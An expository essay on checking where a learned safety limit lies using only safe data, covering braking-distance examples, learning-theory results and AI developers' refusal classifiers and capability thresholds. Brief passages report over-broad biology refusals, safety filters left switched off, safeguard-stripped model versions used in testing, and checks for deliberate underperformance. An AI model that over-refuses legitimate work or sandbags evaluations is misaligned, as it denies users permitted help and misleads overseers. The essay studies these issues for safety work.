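# Checking where a learned safety limit lies without causing the harm it forbids

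## What it means for a learned prohibition to be in the right place

A learned constraint is a rule about what a system must not do, which the system infers from data instead of receiving it from a programmer. Roboticists turned to learned constraints because many prohibitions are hard to write down and easy to forget. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a household robot in a kitchen. The robot should not break the plates, whether its owner asks for toast or for clean dishes, but the owner may never think to mention this because a human helper would not need telling. The robot therefore learns from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of an expert doing a task without breaking the constraint. The learning program looks for actions that would have helped with the task but that the expert avoided,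 and infers that some rule forbids them. AI developers face a related problem when they train a language model to refuse dangerous requests, and when they decide how capable a model may become before it needs stronger protection.

Someone then has to check that the rule is in the right place. The usual way to check a limit is to test on both sides of it, as an engineer does when she hangs weights on a rope until it snaps. She can do this because ropes are cheap. But nobody may run over pedestrians to find the point at which a car can no longer avoid them, or let novices build biological weapons to learn whether an AI model can help them do it, so all the direct evidence has to come from the side of the limit where the harm doesn't happen.

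The restriction is stricter than it looks, because many methods for learning constraints depend on someone having violated them. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, sort existing methods into two families. In the first, a program explores the environment by trial and error and may break the constraint while learning it. Offline versions don't explore, but they still need recordings from policies that may have broken the constraint. The second family uses only the expert's safe behaviour, but assumes that the learner already knows how the system moves and roughly what shape the constraint has. Zhang, Chou and Chiu want to avoid both the violations and these assumptions.

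### A car approaching an obstacle

Take a car on a straight road with an obstacle ahead and no room to steer. Two numbers describe its situation, the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. The brakes can take at most a metres per second off the speed in each second. Stopping therefore takes v/a seconds, and since the speed falls steadily to zero, the average speed on the way is v/2. The car covers

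v/a × v/2 = v²/(2a)

before it stands still. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with brakes that manage 8 m/s², that comes to 25 metres.

The failure set consists of the states in which the car has reached the obstacle, at 0 metres, and the harm has already happened. The unsafe set consists of all states from which the harm can no longer be avoided, which here means every state with d below v²/(2a). It contains the failure set. A car doing 20 m/s at a distance of 24 metres is in the unsafe set because, even under full braking, it will hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. From 15 metres, it will hit at more than 12 m/s. Control engineers call the unsafe set the backward reachable tube, since they compute it by starting from failure and working backwards through the system's motion.

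Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) give the exact definition in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. A state is safe if some way of controlling the system keeps it out of the failure set at every later time, under every possible disturbance, and unsafe otherwise. A disturbance is anything the driver does not control, such as wind or friction. The same way of driving must work for every disturbance, so a state can count as unsafe even though the car would stop in time on most days. If rain may halve the braking rate to 4 m/s², the boundary at 20 m/s moves out from 25 metres to 50.

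The unsafe set depends on the car's speed and brakes, so it can change with the car even when the obstacle stays where it is. Qadri and his co-authors prove that, under idealised assumptions, learning from safe demonstrations recovers the unsafe set, so a rule learned from truck drivers reflects the truck's braking ability. The right comparison for such a rule is the stopping-distance curve d = v²/(2a). An alarm that sounded only on contact would match the failure set perfectly but come too late to prevent the collision.

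### Too loose and too tight

A limit is too loose if it permits something dangerous and too tight if it forbids something safe. For the car at 20 m/s, a limit at 15 metres is too loose and a limit at 60 metres is too tight. A single rule can be too loose at one speed and too tight at another. "Never come closer than 25 metres" is right at 20 m/s. At 30 m/s the car needs a little over 56 metres to stop, so the rule permits a crash. At 10 m/s it needs only about 6 metres, so the rule forbids much ordinary driving, including parking. Measuring how strict the rule is on average would miss both errors.

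Counting violations, such as a car's collisions, can show that a limit is too loose but not that it is too tight. At 20 m/s, a car with its limit at 25, 60 or 600 metres has no collisions, and neither does a car that is never driven. To detect a limit that is too tight, the tester also has to count the safe actions that the limit prevented.

This is a practical worry because learning from safe examples tends to produce constraints that are too strict. Kim and colleagues report that earlier methods often produced constraints forbidding everything the expert had not done. Suppose every driver in the recordings brakes early and never gets within 40 metres at 20 m/s, because passengers dislike hard stops. A minimum distance of 40 metres at that speed fits the recordings, but so does one of 25 metres. Kim and colleagues point out that when two constraints differ only in states the expert never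 visited, it is unclear how the learner should choose between them.

Erring towards a tight limit is sensible when a loose one kills people. But to show that the 40-metre rule is too tight, somebody has to drive to 35 metres. The learned rule forbids this, so the driver has to rely on a separate estimate of the brakes.

### Three questions that "validation" runs together

When a developer reports having validated a learned limit, the word can cover three different claims.

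One meaning is that the system obeys the limit it learned. If a car has learned to stay 30 metres away, a tester can check whether it does by using a foam block on an empty track, so no one gets hurt.

A learned limit can also be in the right place in the sense that it matches what the teachers meant. The drivers who braked early for their passengers' comfort didn't mean to teach that 39 metres is dangerous. Asking them may clear this up, but people who could state their rule precisely would have had less need to teach it by example.

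The remaining claim, and the most important, is that the limit sits where harm begins. The teachers may be wrong about this. Drivers who have only known dry roads might all believe that 25 metres is enough distance to brake. On the first wet day, a car that copied them perfectly and obeys its rule perfectly starts braking 25 metres too late. Neither a compliance score nor a survey of the drivers would have revealed the error. In a simulated test, researchers can compare the learned limit with the true one because they set the true one themselves. Outside the simulator, they don't know the true limit.

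### What a model will do and what it can do

Two limits matter for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The first is the model's refusals, which limit what it will do. The second is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards or must not be released.

Refusals are learned constraints because developers train the model to turn some requests down. Developers often add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for forbidden requests and answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how it builds one in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff write rules separating allowed from restricted content, develop training data from the rules, train the classifier on that data and check the result. When the classifier flags something, a less capable model answers in place of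 Claude Fable 5. If the classifier misses a dangerous answer, the user receives it and the developer cannot take it back.

Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a limit that Anthropic, its developer, knew was too tight. The company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a finer classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the share of sessions that triggered any safeguard at under 5% on average. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology, so the average could be this low even though a nurse or a biology student would have had almost all their biology questions blocked.

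In August the company rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, and biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model dropped by about 85%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that even then, one observer joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

The 85% reduction in blocking is not much evidence of safety by itself, because a classifier that had started missing harmful requests would also block less. Anthropic says it also verified that the new version still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content, which is evidence that the limit matches what the rule-writers meant. It is harder to say whether they drew the line where harm begins, because a laboratory doing beneficial research and one intending harm can make the same request. Anthropic gives two examples of beneficial work that involves dangerous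 material: making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. The company still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with a margin of requests that are very likely harmless.

The errors trade off in other fields too, so measuring only one of them can mislead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a new cybersecurity classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Conversely, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to one-off harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

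A well-placed limit does nothing if nobody switches it on. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters had been off for eleven months. This was a failure of obedience, which work on where to place the limit would not have caught.

With a capability threshold, the developer does the inferring. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, calls this process threat modelling. Developers and subject experts pick a kind of catastrophe, describe how it might happen, and ask which abilities in a model would make it intolerably likely without safeguards. For instance, they may ask whether a lack of laboratory skill is what currently stops novices. They rely on historical data and expert judgement about events that mostly have not happened.

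Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to inventing *new* weapons of that kind.

Crossing a threshold changes the developer's obligations but harms no one by itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research organisation, lists the classifiers, access controls and security controls that Anthropic has committed to keep in place once a model reaches its chemical and biological thresholds. A threshold that is too loose allows a dangerous model to be released with weak protection, while one that is too tight burdens users with heavy restrictions that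 the model did not need.

Developers do revise their safety thresholds. Anthropic (2023) published its thresholds in a Responsible Scaling Policy, and in May 2026 it revised the one for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording covers only substitution for scarce experts and omits other routes to such a weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. We should expect such revisions when no observation establishes where danger starts, and they make it hard to treat any one wording as marking that point.

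Telling which side of the line a model is on can be just as hard. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities partly because the company cannot say with full confidence whether the model has them. Anthropic judges that the model falls short of CB-2 but admits some uncertainty, and it restricts access to the relevant biology anyway.

It is easy to mistake a limit on what a model will do for a limit on what it can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names: Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is for everyone, and Mythos, which is for approved organisations. If Fable blocks a biologist's question, the biologist can't tell from that whether the model knows the answer. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, a refusal,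 or deliberate underperformance. For several of its weapons-related tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier version with the harmlessness safeguards removed because refusals were lowering the scores, though that version still refused occasionally.

Nobody may find out where either limit lies by letting the harm happen, so researchers and developers rely instead on theory, counterfactual reasoning, records of safe operation, simulation, formal proof, harmless proxy tasks and contained test environments.

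## What can be learned from safe examples alone

Theorists began studying how to learn from permitted examples alone in the 1960s, partly because they wanted to know how people learn a language from hearing correct sentences. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Gold, 1967) describes the problem as a game. An opponent picks a set from a list that both players know and shows the learner its members one at a time, in any order, so long as every member eventually appears. After each one, the learner names a set from the list without being told whether it is right. The learner wins if, from some point on, it always names the correct set. For a safety limit, the members are safe situations, and each set on the list corresponds to one place where the limit might lie.

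The game is hard because a larger set can fit the same examples as the true one. Suppose the list has two rules, "stay at least 25 metres away" and "stay at least 20 metres away". If 20 metres is the true limit, somebody will eventually record a safe drive at 22 metres, which rules out the 25-metre rule. If 25 metres is the true limit, no safe recording will ever contradict the 20-metre rule, because that rule permits everything the true one does. The learner can still win by naming the 25-metre rule until it sees a safe drive at less than 25 metres, but if 25 metres is the true limit, it will never know that it has won. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, use a similar pair of sets to show that no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct answer, even with two candidates.

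With an infinite list, this cautious strategy can fail altogether. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof, simplified, goes as follows. Suppose the list contains "every whole number from −1 up", "every whole number from −2 up" and so on without end, and also "all whole numbers". The opponent shows −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and keeps counting until the learner names "from −1 up", which it must do at some point because that may be the true set. The opponent then shows −2 and carries on counting upwards until the learner names "from −2 up", then shows −3, and so on. If the learner ever fails to name the next set, the opponent keeps counting forever, so that set is the true one and the learner has failed to identify it. If the learner always names the next set, the opponent ends up showing every whole number, so the true set is "all whole numbers" and the learner has named a wrong set infinitely often.

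Angluin (1980) worked out exactly which lists a learner can handle. Each set on the list must have what she called a telltale, a finite handful of its members that together rule out every smaller set on the list lying wholly inside it. Once the learner has seen the telltale, it can name the set without the risk that a smaller set inside it was the correct one. In the example above, "all whole numbers" has no telltale, because any handful has a lowest member, say −7, and the smaller set "from −7 up" also contains the whole handful. Every finite list meets Angluin's condition, but few infinite ones do.

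Working out from safe examples alone whether a proposed limit is too loose is no easier than learning the safe set exactly. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program that has seen only true statements can work out if a language model ever produces false ones. They prove that it can do so for exactly those lists on which Gold's learner can succeed. Their proof concerns sets in general, so it also applies if we replace true statements with safe actions and the model's output with what the limit permits. If the program also sees false statements labelled as false, the problem becomes solvable for every countable list. An expert can safely label false statements, but the corresponding examples for a braking limit are crashes.

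### When the shape of the safe set is known

A developer who knows the shape of the safe set can do much better than Gold's learner, which has almost no information about the sets on its list.

Suppose a car drives along a causeway with water on both sides. The safe positions across its width form an interval, but the learner doesn't know where the interval ends. The learner has n positions recorded on safe drives, and it permits only the range from the leftmost to the rightmost. This tightest interval never permits a dangerous position, because anything between two safe positions is also safe. It can only be too tight, forbidding the safe strips between the outermost recordings and the water.

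More recordings make those strips smaller, and a short calculation gives the number needed. Suppose the developer will accept a rule that forbids a share ε of safe driving, and wants the chance of ending up with a worse rule to be at most δ. Mark off a strip at the left edge of the safe interval that contains a share ε/2 of safe driving, and another at the right edge. If at least one recording falls in each strip, the learned rule forbids at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. A single recording misses the left strip with probability 1 − ε/2, so n independent recordings all miss it with probability

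(1 − ε/2)ⁿ ≤ e^(−nε/2).

The same holds on the right, so the chance that either strip stays empty is at most 2e^(−nε/2). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ (2/ε) ln(2/δ).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 this is 200 × ln 40, or about 737.8, so the developer needs 738 recordings. Increasing confidence by cutting δ tenfold to 0.005 raises the number only to 1,199, while cutting ε tenfold to 0.001 raises it to 7,378.

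*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives a more general form of the bound, for any family of sets in which the overlap of any two members is also a member. The number of examples is of order (1/ε)(d + log(1/δ)), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family is. For intervals, d is 2. This bound also comes from the tightest fit, which would not use dangerous examples even if they were available.

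The guarantee depends on the assumed shape being correct. Suppose the causeway has a hole in the middle and every recorded driver steered round it, some on the left and some on the right. The tightest interval then includes the hole, so the rule permits driving into it, even though all 738 recordings are genuine and the arithmetic is correct. Nothing in the recordings contradicts the assumption that the safe positions form an unbroken interval, so the developer needs some other reason to believe it, such as a survey of the road.

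Knowing the shape may not be enough either, even if it is simple. Suppose the safe combinations of speed and load lie on one side of a straight line, but nobody knows where the line runs. A cautious learner permits only the points that lie on the safe side of every line consistent with the recordings. These points form the smallest polygon that encloses the recordings (the convex hull). If the safe combinations all lie on a circle, each new one falls outside the polygon drawn from the earlier ones, so the learner forbids it, however many recordings there are.

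*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way out of this, but a developer who must avoid harm cannot use it freely. The paper revisits a 1984 model by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, in which the learner sees only permitted examples and must never permit anything forbidden, but may also pick a point and ask whether it is permitted. These questions let the learner learn the straight-line rule in two or more dimensions, which it cannot do from the examples alone. In two dimensions, the learner extends the two edges that meet at a corner of the polygon, closes them off into a triangle around all the recordings, and asks about the triangle's three corners. At least one such triangle lies wholly on the safe side, but the learner doesn't know which, so it tries them in turn and may ask about points on the dangerous side.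 In the theory, an oracle answers that these points are forbidden, but on a real road, a developer with no other way to check would find out by causing an accident.

One could instead tolerate a few dangerous permissions, so long as they rarely matter. Balas Natarajan, who studied learning without false permissions in 1987, conjectured that this would not make any more families learnable when the learner must choose its rule from the list. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) disprove this with a small example in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*. A machine has numbered settings, and each rule on the list permits only 1, only 2, or both 1 and 2 plus one further setting. The recordings show many uses of 1 and 2 and nothing else, because people hardly ever use the further setting. Permitting only 1 and 2 would be safe, but that rule isn't on the list, so the learner adds a setting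 at random from N possibilities. Each dangerous setting is permitted with probability at most 1/N, so the average error is tiny.

A small error does not make a learned safety limit safe. The learned rule almost certainly permits one dangerous setting, and the error stays small only because the machine rarely reaches that setting by chance. A program that searches the permitted settings for the most profitable one may select exactly that setting.

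The interval bound avoids this problem because it allows no false permissions, but its ε also refers to the situations the developer sampled. If the 738 recordings come from daytime traffic, the rule may forbid far more than 1% of safe driving at night. This is inconvenient but not dangerous, as long as the same positions are safe at night. If high water covers the edges of the causeway, some recorded positions are no longer safe, and the rule still permits them. The recordings must also be independent, which 738 consecutive readings from one drive are not.

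### Staying safe without knowing the limit

A system may not need to know where the limit is if it can always find something safe to do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that this can be much easier than finding the limit. They keep Gold's game but ask the learner to produce a new member of the hidden set instead of naming the set. The learner achieves what they call "generation in the limit" if, from some point on, everything it produces is a new member of the set.

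Suppose the hidden set consists of evenly spaced whole numbers that run on forever, either upwards only or in both directions. Once the learner has seen 10 and 13, it knows that 16, 19 and 22 must belong, whichever set the opponent chose. It can go on producing valid numbers without ever finding out whether the set also runs downwards. No learner that has to name the set can be sure of winning, by the argument with −1, −2 and −3.

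For harder lists the remaining candidates may have nothing in common beyond the examples already shown, so the learner has to take a chance. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a method that nevertheless works for every countable list of infinite sets:

1. At step t, take the first t sets on the list and drop those that the examples contradict.
2. Call a surviving set critical if it lies inside every surviving set that comes before it on the list. The critical sets then nest inside one another.
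3. Produce a new member of the last critical set.

After finitely many steps, the examples have ruled out every earlier set that does not contain the true one. From then on the true set is critical, and the last critical set is the true set or a subset of it, so everything the learner produces is valid. A learner that instead went down the list, keeping each set until an example contradicted it, could get stuck forever on a set that is too large.

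The method may lose breadth and end up producing members from an ever narrower part of the true set. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) describes a range of tasks between generation and identification, ordered by how much of the set the learner must cover. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, show that a learner can sometimes cover strictly more if it is allowed to keep making errors at a controlled rate. This gain can arise when the opponent permanently withholds a large part of the set, as happens in practice when some safe manoeuvres never appear in the recordings. The trade may be worth making for a chatbot that occasionally invents a date, but it is much harder to accept when an error means a collision.

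Safety adds a difficulty because an output can be both valid and harmful. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) models this with two hidden sets, K for the outputs the system should imitate and H for the harmful ones. The opponent shows examples from both sets and labels each with the set it came from. The safe set contains the outputs in K that are not in H.

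Seeing harmful examples does not guarantee that a learner can identify the safe set, even though Gold found that learners do far better when they also see labelled non-members. An example from K may also belong to H, and the opponent can wait as long as it likes before showing this. Anastasopoulos and colleagues use this delay to prove that identifying the safe set is impossible in general. In their construction, K is all whole numbers, and H contains zero, the positive even numbers and perhaps some negative numbers. The opponent waits until the learner guesses that all negative numbers are safe, then labels −1 harmful. When the learner guesses that everything from −2 downwards is safe, the opponent labels −2 harmful, and so on. If the learner stops making these guesses, the opponent stops too, and the learner is stuck with a wrong answer. Otherwise every negative number is harmful, and the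 learner has guessed too loose a limit infinitely often.

They also prove that producing safe outputs is at least as hard as winning Gold's original game. Under their main definition, a safe generator must eventually stop producing outputs if K leaves it nothing safe to produce. A learner could use such a generator to test whether one set lies inside another, by presenting the first as the set to imitate and the second as harmful, then watching whether the outputs stop. The learner could then sort its surviving candidates from small to large, always name the smallest, and win Gold's game on every list. Since no learner can do that, no generator can be safe in every case.

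Safe generation is still possible in two cases that matter in practice. In the first, every possible K has infinitely many members outside every possible H, so the generator can assume the smallest plausible K and the largest plausible H and produce members of that K that lie outside that H. Without that guarantee, these assumptions can leave nothing to produce, even when safe outputs exist. In the second case, only finitely many members of K are harmful. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that an overly broad definition of harm can make the task intractable, but that it is achievable under narrow ones.

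In these impossibility proofs, "impossible in general" means that every learner fails for some list and some order of examples. One objection to applying them in practice is that developers don't usually face an opponent who arranges the data to fool them, and can often use knowledge of physics or chemistry to shorten the list. Karbasi and colleagues reply to part of this objection by pointing out that their results carry over to examples that arrive at random. They add that their analysis leaves out corrupted data, limits on computing power and users' prompts, all of which make the real task harder. But it also leaves out feedback, which makes the task easier. For example, a company that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests can show experts the model's answers and correct it.

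The positive results deserve at least as much suspicion, because "in the limit" allows any finite number of errors first. A generator that produces a million dangerous outputs and then none ever again counts as a success. For finite lists, Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a number of examples, fixed in advance, after which everything the learner produces is valid. For infinite lists, the learner can never tell whether it has made its last error. The tightest interval is more useful when a single error would be a catastrophe, because it permits nothing dangerous even after only two recordings, provided that the safe set is an interval.

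### What a safe driver's recordings reveal

Recordings of a moving vehicle give a concrete example of Gold's difficulty. Qadri and colleagues prove that safe recordings cannot show whether the driver is trying to avoid only the failure set (here, the obstacle itself) or the whole unsafe set.

Their Lemma 4.1 shows that two drivers with the same car and goals have the same best ways of driving, even if one avoids only the failure set (the obstacle) and the other avoids the whole unsafe set. A driver who never hits the obstacle can't have entered the unsafe set, because every route from there ends in a crash. A driver who stays out of the unsafe set also never hits the obstacle, because the unsafe set contains the failure set.

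The first half of this argument may not hold when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a state counts as unsafe only because the road might be wet. A driver can pass through that state on a dry road and still stop in time. The recording looks safe, so a rule fitted to it will permit a state that is dangerous in the rain.

Theorem 4.2 goes on to show how a program can recover the unsafe set. The program begins with no constraint and trains a simulated driver to pursue the task, with a bonus for varied behaviour that makes it visit every state at least occasionally. It then trains a classifier to tell the simulated driver's states from the expert's. For each state s, the best possible classifier gives the score

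c(s) = log(how often the simulated driver visits s / how often the expert visits s).

The expert's frequency is zero inside the unsafe set, so the score there is infinite. The theorem also assumes that the expert's driving varies enough to visit every safe state occasionally, so the score is finite in all of them. The states with an infinite score are therefore exactly the unsafe set.

The formula relies mainly on the assumption that the expert goes everywhere safe, so that any place the expert never goes must be dangerous. Real drivers don't visit every safe place, and a program that applied the formula to drivers who always brake by 40 metres would forbid 30 metres as well. Qadri and colleagues note that complete coverage is difficult to guarantee. Pooling recordings from many tasks helps, because drivers with different destinations pass through different places. The practical algorithm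 also looks for rewards that the expert gave up, which makes it less likely to forbid a place merely because nobody needed to go there.

To see how close a real program comes, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car whose state is its position and heading, with a round obstacle of radius 1 in the middle of the plane. They tested an agile car and a less agile one. Both had a nominal forward speed of 0.6, which the agile car could change by up to 1.5 in either direction and the less agile car by up to 0.7. The agile car could therefore reverse at up to 0.9, but the less agile one at only 0.1. The agile car could also turn faster. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

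The expert drivers were trained programs that knew where the obstacle was. Qadri and colleagues collected about 200 demonstrations with varied starting points and destinations for the two training sets, one per car, and ran the constraint-learning algorithm of Kim and colleagues on each set. Separately, they computed the true unsafe sets with a numerical solver on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states. The less agile car had the larger unsafe set and also the larger learned constraint. For both cars, the learned constraint resembled the computed unsafe set, with errors that the researchers attribute to places the demonstrations covered poorly. More tasks would have filled some of the gaps, but each task required training a new driver from scratch.

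This is decent evidence that the theorem's conclusion holds even when training is imperfect, at least for one obstacle and a state with three variables. It also explains why earlier researchers could believe they were learning the obstacle itself. Many of them used agile systems, and a vehicle that can stop or turn almost instantly has an unsafe set barely larger than the obstacle.

### Moving a learned limit to another vehicle

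A learned limit reflects the vehicle that produced the recordings, so it may be wrong for another vehicle. The 25-metre limit at 20 m/s, learned from a car that brakes at 8 m/s², is too short for a car that brakes at 4 m/s², which needs 50 metres to stop. The effect of installing the old limit in the second car depends on how that car uses it.

Consider a filter that checks only the present state. It lets the car continue at 20 m/s until it is 25 metres from the obstacle, and then applies the brakes. At 4 m/s², the speed on reaching the obstacle is

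√(20² − 2 × 4 × 25) = √200 ≈ 14 m/s,

or about 51 km/h. The filter has enforced the learned rule faithfully up to the moment when braking began, and by then the crash was unavoidable.

A planner that looks ahead can use the same rule safely if its model accounts for how weak the brakes are. It treats the old limit as a region it must never enter and simulates its braking. In the simulation, braking from 25 metres takes it into that region at once. To stay out until it stops, it must start braking at 50 metres, which is the correct distance. If its model still assumes braking of 8 m/s², the planner makes the same mistake as the filter. Barrier certificates, functions whose properties prove that a modelled system stays out of a given region, depend on the vehicle model in the same way.

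In the other direction, the learned limit is too tight. If it is learned from a truck that brakes at 4 m/s², a car that brakes at 8 m/s² has to stay 50 metres away at 20 m/s, which is twice as far as necessary. Looking ahead doesn't help, because the planner has no information showing that the forbidden states are harmless for the better car.

Qadri and colleagues reach the same conclusion about moving a limit from a less agile system to a more agile one. They also find that a limit from an extremely agile system, which is practically the obstacle itself, doesn't make a planner for a clumsier vehicle more cautious. But they expect a limit from a *moderately* agile system to make the clumsier vehicle overcautious, and this looks too pessimistic. In their set-up, every state that is unsafe for the moderately agile system is also unsafe for the clumsier one. A planner that keeps the clumsier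 vehicle out of its own unsafe set therefore already obeys the transferred limit, so adding that limit causes no extra caution, as in the braking example. The transferred limit causes overcaution only when it forbids something the new vehicle could safely do.

Learning the obstacle itself would be better, since each vehicle could then compute its own limit. Qadri and colleagues suggest, as future work, learning limits from several systems with different abilities and keeping only the states that every limit forbids. At 20 m/s, the truck's limit forbids distances under 50 metres and the car's forbids those under 25, so the overlap is everything under 25 metres. Adding a vehicle that brakes at 16 m/s² would reduce this to 12.5 metres. The overlap comes only as close to the obstacle as the most agile vehicle allows, and it leaves out any dangerous state that even one of the learned limits wrongly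 permits.

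## Counterfactual evidence from choices not taken and from recorded behaviour

A recording of safe driving shows where the driver went but not why she didn't go elsewhere. A road she never used may be deadly, or it may lead somewhere she didn't want to go. To tell these apart, researchers ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently. They work out what an expert gave up by staying safe, reweight old records to estimate the effects of a new way of acting, and replay recorded situations with a different system in control.

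### What the expert gave up

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the inference from forgone reward with an expert who takes the longer of two routes because a lion is on the bridge along the shorter one. A program trained in a simulator without the lion can still infer from the detour that something is wrong with that bridge.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. The program is given a way to score routes, a description of how the vehicle moves, and the points where the expert had to start and finish. If the expert chose the best-scoring safe route, every route that scores better must break some unknown rule. The program collects these better-scoring routes by starting with one and repeatedly changing it in a random direction, by a random amount chosen so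 that the route still scores better than the expert's and remains physically possible.

The program then divides the map into cells and looks for the forbidden ones. Every cell on the expert's route is safe, and every route the expert would otherwise have preferred contains at least one forbidden cell. Suppose a driver spends 12 minutes going round a district when the road through cells A, B and C takes 8. At least one of the three must be forbidden. If other recordings show people driving safely through A and C, it must be B. Without those recordings, the program can't determine which it is.

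Chou and colleagues prove that their method can recover a set of places that are certainly forbidden, though it may miss others. A vehicle that treated every place outside that set as safe could therefore be using a limit far too loose. The tightest interval around safe recordings has the opposite weakness, since it can only be too tight.

The expert need not be perfect if we can bound how far she is from optimal. Suppose a driver takes at most 1 + δ times as long as the fastest permitted route. Then we can conclude that a route breaks a rule only if it takes less than her time divided by 1 + δ. If she may be up to 25% slower than necessary, a 12-minute trip implies that any route under 12/1.25 = 9.6 minutes breaks a rule, including the 8-minute road. If she may be up to 50% slower, the cut-off falls to 8 minutes, and her trip no longer shows that the 8-minute road is forbidden.

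Often several prohibitions fit the recordings. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one that makes the recordings most probable. They assume that the expert usually takes better-paying routes but not always, so that under a set of prohibitions C

P(route) = e^R / Z(C),

where R is the route's reward and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the routes that C still permits. Forbidding a popular route makes Z(C) much smaller and every remaining route more probable.

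Suppose that, with nothing forbidden, a driver would take the direct road 90% of the time, a detour 9% and a third road 1%. Five recordings all show the detour. The probability of that is 0.09⁵, or about 6 in a million. If the direct road is forbidden, the detour's share rises to 0.09/0.10 = 90%, and the probability of all five recordings rises to 59%. Forbidding the third road as well raises both figures to 100%, although there is almost no evidence that this road is forbidden. Choosing only the prohibitions that make the recordings most probable therefore forbids everything the driver didn't do. Anwar and colleagues counteract this with a penalty that favours explanations with few prohibitions.

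Scobee and Sastry also require the chosen constraint to fit every recording. If one reckless driver takes the direct road and survives, their method can't mark that road as forbidden, however many other drivers avoided it.

Kim and colleagues use two competing programs to learn a constraint from an expert's behaviour. The first searches for the highest-reward behaviour that the current constraint permits. The second revises the constraint to penalise whatever the first program does and the expert doesn't. The researchers prove that, with enough rounds, this produces a constraint under which the first program gets at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe.

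This guarantee covers behaviour, and the learned constraint may still be in the wrong place. To recover it exactly, Kim and colleagues need as many distinct experts as there are combinations of state and action, all of them acting right at the limit. A toy world with 100 positions and 4 moves would need 400 experts. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery a distraction in realistic problems. That seems reasonable while the robot keeps to the tasks in the recordings, but anyone who wants to reuse the limit for a new task needs to know where it lies.

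### Imagining a better-paying alternative

The method that Zhang and colleagues developed, Counterfactual KKT, needs only the expert's recordings and the reward the expert was pursuing. It works as follows:

1. Train a neural network on the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Take 24 consecutive steps from a recording and make 64 variants by adding random noise to the actions. Use the network to predict where each variant would lead, and where the expert's own actions would.
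3. Score each by the reward along the way plus an estimate of what could still be earned from its final state. Keep the variants that beat the expert.
4. Train a second network, which represents the constraint, to rate the kept variants as forbidden and the expert's steps as permitted.

No robot carries out the variants, so a violation in one of them harms nobody. The estimate in step 3 is needed because a short stretch can be misleading. A runner who sprints the first 200 metres of a marathon will be ahead of the champion at that point, but this doesn't mean a rule forbids sprinting.

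Lemma 1 of the paper gives the conditions under which a better score proves a violation. The score of a sequence of actions u lasting H steps is

J(u) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V*(x_H).

The rewards at each step are r₀, r₁ and so on, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and x_H is the state after the last step. V* is the highest reward still obtainable from x_H without breaking the constraint, or minus infinity if no safe continuation exists. The lemma assumes that the expert's trajectory is the best safe one, so if J(u) is higher than the expert's score over the same steps, u must break the constraint at some point during those steps.

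Suppose, for contradiction, that u scores higher without breaking the constraint. If there is no safe way to continue from x_H, u scores minus infinity, so it can't score higher. If there is a safe way, following u and then the best safe continuation gives a safe trajectory that starts from the expert's own state and earns more than the expert did. This is impossible because the expert's trajectory was the best safe one.

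The program relies on learned approximations of the motion and of V*, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the kept variants against the true constraints of five simulated tasks. Depending on the task, 92% to 100% of them contained a violation.

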